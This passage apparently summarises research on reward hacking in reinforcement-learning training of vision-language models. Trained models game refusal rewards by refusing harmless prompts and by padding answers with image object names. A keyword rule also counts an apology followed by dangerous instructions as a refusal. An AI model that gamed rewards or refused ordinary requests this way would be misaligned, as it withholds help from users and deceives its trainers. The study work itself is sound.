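| Prompt | Refusal | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3.0 | −3.0 |
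| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2.0 | 0.5 |

This reward is higher for the right response when a prompt is clearly risky or clearly harmless. But a model that can't distinguish the two scores higher on average by refusing whenever a prompt has more than a one-in-three chance of being risky. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 234 of 649 were risky, or 36%. Refusing everything would therefore average about 0.12 points, while answering everything would average −0.12. A deduction of 0.01 per word gave short refusals a further advantage.

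A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each trained model's answer exploited the reward instead of doing the task. Its criteria mainly covered needless refusals and stock phrases. The researchers also tested two more elaborate rewards. One added points for using the same words as a reference answer. The other also added points for naming things visible in the image and deducted points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of those things. The next table shows the share of answers the judge labeled as exploits, on prompts that were clearly risky or harmless.

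| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference words | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With image words as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited the rewards less, but all of them still did so. Adding ambiguous prompts raised the smallest model's exploitation rate under the simplest reward to 48.1%. Matching the reference answer helped because a refusal shares few words with a useful reply.

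The check for image words made things worse at every size. A model could earn points by listing objects without using them to answer the question. When the researchers replaced the word list with a model that judged whether the answer reflected the image, the rate of exploits fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That test used chart questions instead of safety questions, so the different task may partly explain the better result.

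The rule for recognising refusals could count real violations as refusals. It searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so an answer containing an apology followed by dangerous instructions would receive the full 3 points for a refusal. The published rates give little indication of how often this happened, because the judge focused on needless refusals.

In a harsher test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points whatever the question, and most other answers earned −1 or less. With GRPO, the judge classified between 48% and 53% of answers as exploits, depending on model size. It classified 67% to 68% as exploits with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division dilutes extreme rewards, which would make it protective when the extreme reward is a mistake. But division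 alone can't explain the difference, because DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by the spread, reached 67.2% on the smallest model and 45.5% on the 8B model.
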